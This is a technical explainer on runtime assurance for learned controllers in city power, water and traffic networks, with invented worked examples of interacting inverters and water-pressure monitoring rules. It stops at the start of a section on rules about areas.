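# Runtime assurance for city power, water and transport networks run by distributed intelligent controllers

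## What runtime assurance is and how a city's networks are controlled

Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe during operation by monitoring an unproven controller and overriding it when necessary. Engineers developed it for industrial plants and aircraft. It now attracts interest for power, water and transport networks because machine learning can cut the cost of running them but can also occasionally produce a command that no operator would have given. Unlike a typical aircraft, a city has many controllers, belonging to different organisations, that act on the same physical networks at the same time.

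For example, a neural network might set the pump speeds at a station that fills a storage tank, having been trained to favour pumping when electricity is cheap. The water must never fall below a fixed level, because the water below that level is reserved for a fire or a burst main. The neural network is the learned controller. It performs well, but there is no proof that it always will. A monitor, a small program that reads the tank gauge, checks whether the water has fallen below the limit or is about to. The governor has authority over the pumps and can block, change or replace the neural network's command. The replacement comes from the fallback controller, a simple controller that the utility has trusted for years, such as a rule that runs the pumps at full speed until the tank is full.

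Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, designed a similar controller. In each time slot it reads the water level $x_h$ and chooses a pumping action $u_h$. The next level is $x_{h+1} = x_h + g(u_h) - w_h$, where $g(u_h)$ is the water pumped in and $w_h$ the water consumed. The controller limits a running total of risk rather than enforcing a fixed minimum level. This total grows as the level strays from its nominal value and as the pumps draw more power, and it may never exceed $(1+\lambda)$ times the total that a trusted traditional controller would have accumulated under the same demand. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the learned controller may accumulate up to 10% more risk than the traditional one. Sending the pumps a fixed weighted average of the two controllers' commands would be simpler, but they prove that this cannot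 guarantee the bound for every learned policy unless the learned controller's weight is zero. In tests on the water supply of a building, not a city, their method cut energy and environmental costs and kept to the constraint. The guarantee is only as good as the traditional controller used for comparison.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of these parts is the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted decision module switches between the learned controller and the fallback controller. At the pumping station, each cycle begins with a measurement of the tank level and the pump speeds. Both controllers use it to compute a command, so the fallback's command is ready if needed. The monitor then estimates the state the tank would reach under the learned controller's command and applies the switching condition, the test that decides when control passes to the fallback. If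 the predicted state passes, the decision module sends the learned controller's command to the pumps unaltered; otherwise it sends the fallback's. The pumps act on that command, and a new measurement starts the next cycle. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states the rule compactly: the actual command $u_{act}$ equals the backup command $u_b$ when the switching condition requires it, and the desired command $u_{des}$ otherwise.

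The decision module mainly checks the state that a command would produce, rather than the command itself. Lui Sha, the computer scientist behind the design, explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), starting with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow program they have verified and a fast one they cannot verify. They run the fast one first, with a time limit, and allow it only to rearrange the list, never to add or delete an item. One pass through the output shows whether it is in order. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. A pump command is harder to check because nobody can tell by inspecting it whether it is correct. For safety, though, it is enough to establish that the state after the command will still be within the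 range that the simple controller can stabilise. The decision module rejects any command that might lead outside that range and allows all others.

Switching is abrupt, and near the boundary the output can flip back and forth, which wears out actuators. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe a second family of governors, which correct the controller gradually by computing the safe command closest to the desired one. These governors need more computation and a better mathematical description of the safe region.

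Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built Simplex to replace software in plants that could not be stopped. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that rejected a demonstrated process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs of their choice, and the pendulum's control did not get worse. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) also presented Simplex as a way to change software in a running system. According to Crenshaw (2008), by the time of Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" the design had become a general way to combine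 a high-assurance controller with a high-performance one. The best-known uses are in aviation. The Boeing 777 has sophisticated flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747; as Sha interprets the design, the first should fly within the envelope of the second. On the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System monitors a human pilot. In May 2016 it rolled a student's aircraft level and pulled it out of a dive after he had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. A standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, now covers the approach, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still use Simplex as the run-time layer.

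### Safe, recoverable and failed states

A state of the system is safe if every limit holds at that moment. It has failed if some limit is already broken. Neither definition says anything about the next hour, and that is where the third one comes in: a state is recoverable if the fallback controller, taking over now, can keep every limit intact from here on. All recoverable states are safe, but some safe states are not recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything. It can stop only if the square of its speed is no more than twice its braking rate times the remaining distance, and at that speed it plainly cannot. (Their own vocabulary is stricter. They call the states within the limits the constraint set, and keep the word "safe" for the recoverable ones.)

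The same gap exists in a tank, but it develops more slowly. In an invented example, the floor is 1 metre, and evening demand exceeds what the pumps can supply at full speed, so the level drops 0.2 metres an hour for four hours whatever anyone does. The tank therefore needs to start the evening at 1.8 metres or more. If it starts at 1.5 metres, it is half a metre above the limit and no alarm sounds, yet it will cross the floor two and a half hours later. A monitor that only compares the level with the floor would act far too late, so a switching condition has to test for recoverability as well as safety.

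Recoverability also depends on the fallback. A larger standby pump would make 1.5 metres recoverable, while a fallback that starts slowly would make fewer states recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues call the outer limit of recoverability the viability kernel. Outside it, no controller working within the equipment's physical capacity can prevent a failure.

The 1995 report divides states a little differently, into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A system in a hazardous state can still avoid a mishap. Leaving the operational region sets off ordinary safety devices, as when too large a current trips a circuit breaker. The safety margin is the distance between the operational states and a mishap.

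### What replaces proof, and what it takes for granted

The older way to justify a controller is to show before deployment that it meets its requirements. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as extremely improbable at about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate that, since a thousand aircraft flying without a break for a century would log fewer hours. Mathematical proof can sometimes do what testing cannot, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Runtime assurance leaves engineers less to verify, namely the monitor, the switch and usually the fallback. That work does not grow with the size of the learned controller. Engineers also don't need to repeat it each time someone retrains the neural network, which may be the more important advantage for a utility.

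Runtime assurance still leaves a lot to prove. Sha asks for evidence that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works under every fault the designers have assumed. A fallback that shares a processor with the neural network, and freezes when the neural network does, meets none of these conditions. Hobbs and colleagues note that runtime assurance also adds parts that can break and places an intruder can attack. They advise using a simple controller without runtime assurance wherever it meets the requirements, which is presumably the case at many pumping stations.

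Runtime assurance depends on a fallback that can be trusted. A car can brake to a standstill, and a road junction can show red on every approach. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to loiter in a safe circle. A power network has no safe stop either, since switching it off is the failure the operators want to prevent. Designers can relax the requirement for a verified fallback by having the computer simulate the fallback's manoeuvre in advance at every step and keep the last one that ended safely ready for use, but they must then trust the simulation.

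For many utilities, the last fallback is people working valves and switches by hand. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. These are self-assessments reported third-hand, but they suggest that manual operation is a less reliable fallback than it sounds.

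The monitor also needs reliable measurements. If the level gauge sticks at 2 metres, the pumping station's monitor cannot detect an unsafe water level. The F-16 system will not start a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, because a false reading of the aircraft's attitude could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

Runtime assurance also needs enough time to act. In the version of Simplex that runs on three computers, Sha and colleagues prove that the other computers remove a misbehaving controller within twice the longest sampling period after its fault becomes detectable. If the computers sample once a minute, removal can take up to two minutes. That delay hardly matters for a storage tank, but a short circuit will burn out equipment long before then.

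### The layers of control and their timescales

Industrial engineers commonly describe control systems with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in several countries, describes the model. The lowest level contains field devices, which include sensors and the valves, motors and switches that move things. Local controllers are the next level up. They are often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that each regulate one process. The level above is local supervision, where operators watch and command equipment through screens and software, usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Site-wide systems come next, collecting records and supporting decisions over a larger area, and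 business networks are at the top.

Protection devices and interlocks matter more for safety than their place in that stack would suggest. Protection devices disconnect or stop equipment when a measurement passes a hard threshold. Interlocks make dangerous combinations of actions impossible, such as a lift moving with its doors open or a junction showing two conflicting green lights. At the other end of the stack, optimisers compute setpoints, the target voltages, pressures or tank levels that local controllers then hold. The times below are order-of-magnitude engineering estimates, and installations vary a good deal.

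| Layer | Power | Water | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and interlocks | Relay opens a breaker on a short circuit: tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Pressure switch stops a pump: seconds | Conflict monitor forces signals to flash: under a second |
| Local controllers | Voltage and generator control: fractions of a second to seconds | Pump speed and valve position: seconds to minutes | Signal phases: seconds |
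| Control room | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes |
| Optimisers issuing setpoints | Minutes to a day ahead | Pump schedules, following tanks that fill and drain over hours | Signal plans: minutes to hours |

In power networks, protection and the faster local controllers act too quickly for a person to step in, and often too quickly for a message to travel to a distant computer and back, so governors at those two layers have to be installed beside the equipment. Stored water levels change more slowly, and an operator may have time to telephone someone. But a valve that closes too fast can send a damaging pressure surge down a pipe within seconds, however full the tank is.

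What a governor checks also depends on the layer at which the learned controller works. If the controller drives a pump directly, the governor filters its commands. If it is an optimiser that sends setpoints to a local controller, a reference governor can limit those setpoints before they arrive. Hobbs and colleagues treat reference governors as related to runtime assurance rather than as a form of it, but the setpoint may be the more natural place to intervene in utilities, because the trusted local controller still runs the equipment. They also describe nested designs for unmanned aircraft, in which stability, guidance, route and mission each have a separate monitor and fallback.

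### Many owners, one physical system

Control of a city's networks is distributed, in that no single computer runs them and no single organisation owns them. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* reports that private companies make up 80 per cent of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure. A speaker in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) said the US has about 100,000 water districts. He said the large utilities run several plants with distributed SCADA systems, while the small ones have one to three technical employees. A safety design that assumes a specialist on call for each monitor would not work at the small utilities.

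Each controller also has only partial information. A pumping station has its own pressures and levels, perhaps a demand forecast, and usually no data on the loading of the electrical feeder that supplies it. Its pumping still affects the power network. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that water systems use about 4 per cent of the world's electricity, and that pumping can account for up to 80 per cent of the energy in a municipal system. When a learned controller shifts pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, it shifts electrical load too, and so do all its neighbours if they follow the same price. The controller's water-level limit does not cover electrical load.

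### Where learned systems advise and where they act

It is hard to say how much of this equipment learned systems already control, partly because "AI" covers so much. CISA's definition includes ladder logic, the decades-old rule language of PLCs, and some conventional safety systems, though the guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models. Its table of uses places predictive machine learning mostly in the operational levels and language models in the business networks. The examples in the supervisory levels are advisory. Models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, predict maintenance, or recommend actions that a person then takes. The examples of direct action are at lower levels, where some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for load balancing, anomaly detection and "maintaining a known safe state". Using a learned model for that last task deserves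 some suspicion, since runtime assurance reserves the task for the simplest component available. The table mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no numbers for either.

Other accounts from 2026 agree but are less precise. OpenMined lists dashboards that supplement SCADA, real-time load management and, more recently, multi-agent tools that support decisions. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion piece in the security trade press, says utilities use AI to optimise load balancing and transport systems use it to coordinate traffic flows. Such phrases could describe AI that recommends an action on a screen or AI that sends a command to a switch, a difference that matters greatly for safety. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes growing use of embodied AI, meaning AI that works through physical machines, for tasks that include monitoring.

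Learned controllers can act without restrictions in simulation. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), includes a model of a residential town's water network in which a learned controller runs the pumps. The controller achieved higher resilience than the default rules, which switch pumps according to tank level, and its results varied little between runs. A good average over simulated demand is a reason to want such a controller, but it doesn't limit how badly the controller could perform on its worst day. An operator would keep a simple controller, like the tank-level rules it outperformed, as a fallback.

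Zheng and colleagues want foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to help with perception and planning but not to control physical equipment directly. In practice, this limit may not hold for long. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and keeping transport safe. They expect it to gradually displace human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to step in while something is going wrong.

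## How controllers that work alone can fail together

Engineers usually test a controller by itself, against a model of the equipment it will run. A controller that passes can still contribute to a failure once it shares wires or pipes with others like it. Such a failure is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole network that appears only when its controllers interact. It can happen even when no device breaks, every controller follows its settings exactly, and none uses machine learning.

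Controllers can disturb one another through the physical system they share, because each one's actions change the measurements its neighbours respond to. Their objectives can conflict, so that one undoes what another has done. They can also adapt to one another, so that settings chosen for a neighbour's old behaviour no longer suit its new behaviour. These causes of failure overlap in practice, and the evidence is by far the strongest for disturbance through the shared physical system.

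### Feedback through shared physics

Voltage control on a street with solar panels is the clearest case. The panels feed the street through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. On a sunny afternoon, their output raises the voltage. An inverter can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network, doing no net work but still shifting the voltage. Many inverters follow a fixed curve, absorbing or supplying more reactive power the further the voltage at their own terminals strays from nominal. They work alone for practical reasons. Zhu and Liu (2015) noted in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* that coordinated schemes need high-quality communications, which almost no local distribution network had.

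The following example is invented, but its mathematics has the same form as the published models. A shared line with a reactance of 0.3 runs from the transformer to the street, and each inverter sits at the end of its own short branch with a reactance of 0.1. (Reactance determines how far a given amount of reactive power moves the voltage.) One unit of reactive power from an inverter therefore moves its own voltage by 0.4 and each neighbour's voltage by 0.3. The matrix $X$ collects these effects, with 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.3 everywhere else. Let $q(t)$ list the inverters' reactive power in round $t$, measured from the values at which the street would settle, and let $k$ be the slope of the curve. If every inverter jumps straight to the value on its curve, then

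$$q(t+1) = -kXq(t).$$

If a passing cloud leaves a single inverter with $k = 2$ one unit above its settled value, the voltage is off by 0.4 and the next command is −0.8. The commands after that are 0.64, −0.51 and 0.41. Each overshoot is a fifth smaller than the last, so the voltage settles and the inverter would pass a bench test.

Suppose a second, identical inverter is connected, and each inverter adds 0.4 to its own voltage and 0.3 to its neighbour's for every unit it is too high. If both start one unit too high, each voltage is 0.7 too high. Both respond with −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74. These swings keep growing, so the pair is unstable even though each inverter is stable alone.

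The eigenvalues of $kX$ explain why. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a pattern of commands without changing their proportions. When the two inverters move together, the factor is 2 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.4. When they move in opposite directions, their effects on the shared line cancel and the factor is 2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.2. The minus sign in the equation reverses the direction each round. A pattern dies out if its factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A disturbance at a single inverter is enough to start the growth, because it contains some of the pattern in which both move together. Commands of 1 and 0 become −0.8 and −0.6, then 1.00 and 0.96, then −1.38 and −1.37, by which point the inverters are moving almost in step.

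For $n$ inverters the largest eigenvalue is $k(0.1 + 0.3n)$, so it rises with every new connection.

| Inverters on the street | Largest factor, k = 1 | Largest factor, k = 2 | Largest factor, k = 2, half-way moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

With the gentler slope of 1, two inverters settle, three oscillate indefinitely at a constant size, and four produce growing oscillations, even though the fourth household installed the same approved device as the other three. On a real street, the oscillations would stop growing once the inverters ran out of reactive power, but they would continue. Pressure valves on a water main can also oscillate against each other, and a small change of speed can grow as it passes down a line of vehicles.

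The last column of the table shows a remedy. Suppose each inverter moves only half-way from its present output to the value on its curve:

$$q(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}q(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}kXq(t).$$

For the pair with $k = 2$, the factor for moving together becomes 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the one for moving in opposite directions becomes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Both are well below 1 in magnitude, so the pair settles. But the remedy fails with five inverters on the street and the same $k$, because the factor for moving together is then 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 and the inverters oscillate again.

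### What theory adds to the example

Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018) proved the general version in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*. Their model allows curves of different shapes, limits on reactive power and a dead band (a range around nominal voltage in which the inverter does nothing). The network settles if $\sigma_{max}(\overline{A}X) < 1$, where $\overline{A}$ lists the steepest slope of each inverter's curve and $\sigma_{max}$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any pattern of commands. They also give a simpler test, under which the network settles if the steepest slope on the network times the largest row total in $X$ is below 1. A network that fails these tests may still settle. On the invented street, both tests give the same answer as the eigenvalue because every inverter is in the same position.

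Zhu and Liu reached an equivalent limit for inverters with equal slopes. They expected instability to become more likely as a network grows or its main line gets longer. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) concludes that, in practice, inverters on long rural lines need gentler slopes, especially near the far end, and that giving every inverter the same slope risks instability.

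Zhou and colleagues proved that there is exactly one settled state, however steep the curves are, and that it strikes the best balance, as weighted in their model, between voltage errors and the cost of supplying reactive power. This balance follows from the curves, without any inverter computing it. A planning study that looks only for the settled state will therefore find a good one, even on a network that would never reach it.

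Steeper curves also bring the settled voltage closer to nominal, which gives utilities a reason to want them. In the invented pair, a disturbance that would otherwise shift both voltages by 1 leaves an error of $1/(1 + 0.7k)$ at slope $k$, which is 0.59 at a slope of 1 and 0.42 at a slope of 2. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a Southern California Edison distribution line with five solar generators, using the full power-flow equations instead of the linear approximation. As they raised the slope from 1 to 200, the calculated settled voltage moved steadily closer to nominal, but above a slope of 26 the simulated voltage oscillated and never settled.

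Moving each inverter only a fraction of the way to its new setting at each step largely removes this conflict. At a slope of 27, the simulated line settled once the steps were small enough. The proof holds for any fraction below $2/(1 + \lambda_{max}(\overline{A}X))$, where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For the invented pair, this limit is 0.83. Smaller steps don't change the state the network settles into, so it keeps the accuracy of the steep curve.

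In Zhu and Liu's simulation of a 16-node line, inverters that jumped straight to their curves swung between two operating points, and moving only 30 per cent of the way each time stopped this. With smaller fractions, the inverters took longer to settle. The permitted fraction depends on $X$, so whoever sets it needs to know something about the network or leave a generous margin.

### Field and laboratory evidence

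Real inverters change their output gradually instead of jumping in rounds. *Derivation of a Q(U)-control tolerance band for inverters*, by Schoeneberger, Patzack and colleagues, describes a European standard that requires the output to approach its new value with an adjustable time constant of 3 to 60 seconds. This lag has the same effect as the partial moves in the example.

They also report that an earlier field test on a medium-voltage network produced slow voltage swings, about one every 20 seconds, after engineers deliberately gave the controller wrong settings. Unwanted oscillations also occurred in two other studies they cite. Because the account is second-hand and the wrong settings were intentional, it shows that the mechanism can occur on real equipment but gives little evidence of how often it does.

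In a Munich laboratory, Esslinger and Witzmann (2013) connected three commercial inverters from different manufacturers to a reproduction of a rural low-voltage line for *Experimental Study on Voltage Dependent Reactive Power Control Q(V) by Solar Inverters*. They saw no instability when they tested sudden jumps in power, ramps, and the recorded output of a solar plant on a day of passing clouds. They concluded that this kind of control would not cause stability problems in low-voltage networks. That conclusion is broad for a test of three inverters, because in theory the danger grows with the number of inverters and the length of the line. At a larger scale, Constantin, Kjær and Lazar (2012), in *Voltage regulation (MV) by means of Q(U)*, compared a model of a 12 MVA solar plant with measurements from the plant and a laboratory, and used the model to look for the point at which voltage control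 becomes unstable.

The most useful evidence comes from a German project that combined simulation with work in three laboratories and on three field grids. Marggraf, Laudahn and colleagues conclude in *U-Control* that inverters with the required lag are stable even in the worst case they simulated, provided that the change from zero to full reactive power is spread over at least 2 per cent of nominal voltage and the measurement lags by no more than 0.6 seconds. They also found that steep curves use reactive power most efficiently, and they limited the slope only for stability.

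To find a demanding case, the project's researchers ranked about 200 German networks by $\sum X_i Q_{max,i}$, the sum of each generator's maximum reactive power times the reactance between it and the transformer. Much like the row totals of $X$, this index measures how strongly the devices could shift the voltage if they all acted in the same direction. The highest-ranked network had 19 generators totalling 1,000 kilowatts.

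The risk seems to lie mainly in bad settings, and some inverters with bad settings can disturb the rest. *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022) simulates this on a standard test network of 8,500 nodes. Oscillations spread when some of the inverters at each node received unstable control curves.

### Conflicting objectives

Controllers with different purposes can cancel each other's work even when no oscillation builds up. Besides regulating voltage, an inverter has to detect when its part of the grid has lost its connection to the main network, so it can stop feeding a section that everyone assumes is dead. Both functions issue commands for reactive power. In the U-Control simulations, these commands could add up to zero even though both controllers were in the same inverter, from the same manufacturer. The inverter then did nothing,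 and detection took up to two seconds longer. This happened only when reactive power could change too quickly, and Marggraf and colleagues deal with it by limiting how fast the voltage controller responds.

Conflicts between controllers are harder to find when the controllers belong to different organisations. If a water utility overloads an electrical feeder by pumping when electricity is cheap, neither the utility nor the grid operator has made a mistake by its own standards.

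Two devices that regulate the same voltage can also conflict. A load tap changer (LTC) corrects a transformer's voltage in steps by switching between connections on its winding. *Parameter Conditions to Prevent Voltage Oscillations Caused by LTC-Inverter Hunting* (2021) calls it "hunting" when devices repeat a sequence of actions that makes the voltage rise and fall periodically. Utilities have seen tap changers hunt against each other since the 1980s. The paper's simulations show that badly chosen settings can also make tap changers and inverters hunt.

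Marggraf and colleagues are more reassuring about this pairing. In their field tests, 96 per cent of tap-changer steps left the inverters supplying the same amount of reactive power or less, so the two kinds of device mostly helped each other. They warn, however, about inverters installed with the wrong sign. Manufacturers differ on whether absorbing reactive power counts as positive or negative, and an inverter set to the wrong convention raises a voltage that is already too high. It can then oscillate against a tap changer that is working correctly. Two voltage regulators with the same time delay step at the same moment, and the combined jump can exceed the limits on light flicker.

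### Adaptation to one another

So far every slope has been fixed. But a learned controller, or any software that tunes itself, may keep changing its behaviour, and its neighbours may too.

In the invented street, two inverters start with a slope of 1, and the largest factor is 0.7. Tuning software on the first inverter tries a slope of 1.5. The largest factor rises to 0.88, so the street still settles, and the first inverter's remaining voltage error falls from 0.59 to 0.52. The change is an improvement by any local measure. The software on the second inverter then makes the same change for the same reason, which raises the factor to 1.05, and the street no longer settles. Each change passed a fair test against the neighbour's original slope. Testing both changes together would have exposed the problem, but two households or two utilities have no particular reason to arrange that.

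Adaptation can also stabilize an unstable network if it makes controllers react less strongly. *Lyapunov Stability of Smart Inverters Using Linearized DistFlow Approximation* (2020) simulates inverters that adjust their own curves to counteract voltage oscillation, using only local information. The 2022 work on the 8,500-node network damps oscillations by adding a correction to the voltage input of each inverter's curve. Software that responds to oscillation can make the curve less aggressive, but manufacturers are free to include only software that minimizes voltage error, which tends to make the curve steeper.

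### RAND's game between grid operators

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) studies how organisations, rather than devices, adjust to one another. It is a working paper from RAND, a US research institute, and has not been formally peer reviewed. It adapts a game published by Wang and colleagues in 2020. The two types of player are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which earn money from consumption and decide how much load to take on.

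If $P_i$ is the amount a player chooses and $\Delta$ is the mismatch between supply and demand across the whole grid, a generator's payoff is

$$u_i = -(\alpha_i P_i^2 + \beta_i P_i) - \lambda|\Delta|.$$

The first part is the cost of generation, and the second is a penalty that every player shares for the mismatch. An aggregator's payoff replaces the cost with a benefit from consumption. Social welfare is the total benefit minus the total cost minus the penalty.

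In each round, one randomly selected player chooses a new action with probability proportional to $e^{Tu_i}$, unless a communication fault has cut that player off. Better actions are more likely, especially when $T$ is large, but a bad choice is always possible. The players respond to each other's latest choices and do not learn from experience, so "AI-enabled" here means only that a player has some advantage over the rest. Tapia and colleagues modelled four such advantages: considering a wider range of actions, deciding more often, losing contact half as often, and choosing the best action more reliably.

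Only the wider range of actions did harm. It let AI-enabled operators consider every possible action, while the others could consider only those close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds at each level of adoption, from one AI-enabled operator of each type up to twelve. With few AI-enabled operators, welfare rose and stayed near its best level, with average final values of around −15,000. As their number grew, welfare rose faster, but in more of the runs it then fell towards a poor equilibrium at about −4.5 million. In the baseline runs, welfare never recovered after reaching this level.

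The paper gives no exact share at which this begins. It says the grid reached its best level only when AI-enabled operators were in the minority. One passage describes the case that settled fastest without trouble as having three operators of each type, while another gives the number as six.

When an operator with limited options chooses badly, the error is small and the next operator can make up for it. If every option is open, the error can be enormous, and the next operator may be the wrong type to correct it, lack the capacity, or add an error of its own.

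The remedy is to limit how far each controller can go before the others have had a chance to respond. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI-enabled operators to actions near their current one, the runs settled at about −970,000. This avoided the collapse but was far worse than the outcome with a few unrestricted operators, and they suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better. The inverters' partial moves impose a similar limit.

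The result is weaker evidence about AI than it may appear. In the 2020 game, every operator could consider every action, and when Tapia and colleagues rebuilt that game, many runs collapsed there too, which they could not fully reconcile with the published results. The harm seems to come from combining a wide choice of actions with occasional bad decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. RAND's article for general readers describes thousands of simulations of "a working power grid", but the model is a game about payoffs that does not simulate a grid's dynamic stability or explicitly represent line overloads or substation failures. The result supports limiting how far an automated operator can move in one step, but it does not show how many such operators a real grid could tolerate.

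### What a monitor on each device would miss

Each inverter on the invented street could have a monitor that checks whether the voltage is within limits, the command is within the inverter's capacity and the inverter is following its curve. With a slope of 1, adding the fourth inverter raises the largest per-round growth factor from 1.0 to 1.3. This does not change any reading while the street is at its settled state, so all four monitors report normal operation. After a disturbance, they continue to do so until the swing crosses a limit, which takes nine rounds if the swing begins at a tenth of the permitted deviation.

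A monitor that stores past measurements could do better, because it can detect a growing voltage oscillation from a single point. Zhu and Liu suggest that each inverter could shorten its steps when its own voltage oscillates. However, such a monitor detects the oscillation only after it has begun, and it cannot determine whether its own inverter or a neighbour's is the cause. If monitors respond by disconnecting their inverters, the same swing may cause many to disconnect at once.

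Whether a monitor detects swings also depends on what it measures. Schoeneberger and colleagues simulated generators whose output wavered around its proper path and calculated the standard index for flickering lights, which measures what the human eye notices in a lamp. For wavering that died away and was slower than one cycle a second, the index hardly changed, even when the wavering reached half of the generators' full reactive power. A monitor that relied on this index could easily miss swings as slow as those in the field test, which took 20 seconds each.

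A device-level monitor also lacks the information to judge whether an inverter's fallback controller can bring the voltage back. That depends on what the neighbouring inverters do in the meantime, and the monitor does not measure their slopes. The operators in RAND's game were in a similar position, since the rules allowed even the moves that led to collapse. To calculate the street's stability margin, someone needs the slope of every inverter and a map of the lines between them, and must repeat the calculation whenever a household connects another inverter.

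## What monitors check and what they can see

A monitor is useful only if someone has written its safety condition precisely enough for a computer to evaluate, and if its measurements are good enough to check that condition. Cities usually start with rules in English, scattered through laws, permits and operating manuals. Their sensors are far apart, have slightly mismatched clocks and sometimes give false readings.

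### From a written rule to a formula

Suppose a water utility lets the pressure in a street main dip below 25 metres, provided that it recovers within ten minutes. (Utilities often give pressure as the height of the column of water it could support.) Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions like this one, on measurements that change over time. It combines simple comparisons, such as $p > 25$, with "and", "not" and a few operators for time. The operator $\square_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment between $a$ and $b$ from now", and $\lozenge_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment between $a$ and $b$ from now". A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. With time in minutes, the utility's rule becomes

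$$\square_{[0,10]}\,\lozenge_{[0,10]}\,(p > 25).$$

At every moment in the next ten minutes, the pressure is either already above 25 metres or will rise above that level within ten minutes of that moment.

STL also gives a margin of satisfaction, which the literature calls robustness. The margin of $p > 25$ is simply $p - 25$. "At every moment" takes the smallest margin in its interval, "at some moment" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. Here is the calculation for an invented gauge that takes a reading every five minutes:

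| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (m) | 31 | 28 | 24 | 23 | 27 |
| Pressure minus 25 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Largest margin in the next ten minutes | 6 | 3 | 2 | | |

The smallest number in the last row is 2, so the readings satisfy the rule with a margin of 2 metres. A stricter rule, that pressure must always exceed 25 metres, would have a margin of −2 metres. Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) state in *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* that the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same if every reading is wrong by less than the margin. A gauge accurate to 1 metre is therefore good enough here.

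The margin does not protect against pressure changes between readings. The dip began between minutes 5 and 10 and ended between minutes 15 and 20, so it may have lasted as long as 15 minutes and broken the rule as the utility wrote it. The formula also needs readings up to minute 20, which is too late for a governor that must act before harm becomes unavoidable. Its monitor has to evaluate the formula on predicted pressures instead, and errors in those predictions can make the verdict wrong.

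*CityResolver*, by Ma, Stankovic and Feng, measures how badly a rule was broken by the share of time in violation, the total excess over time and the worst excess. It uses all three because the worst excess isn't always the best measure. For example, it compares two ways of running a city for 25 minutes under a noise limit of 50 decibels. One breaks the limit for 12 minutes, while the other breaks it for only 2 minutes but by three times as much. The paper recommends using the worst excess for hard limits. The minimum water reserve for firefighting is a hard limit, because even two minutes with an empty tank could coincide with a fire.

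Translating rules into symbols can also introduce mistakes. *CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) expresses the rule against vehicle collisions as a number of collisions below zero, which is impossible. The list of rules in *CityResolver* requires emergency vehicles to wait at a junction for more than ten seconds, although the text requires the opposite. These are presumably write-up errors, but a monitor using the first formula would raise an alarm constantly, and one using the second would flag every ambulance that got through quickly. Someone other than the author should check a monitor's formulas, ideally against recorded data with known violations.

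### Rules about areas

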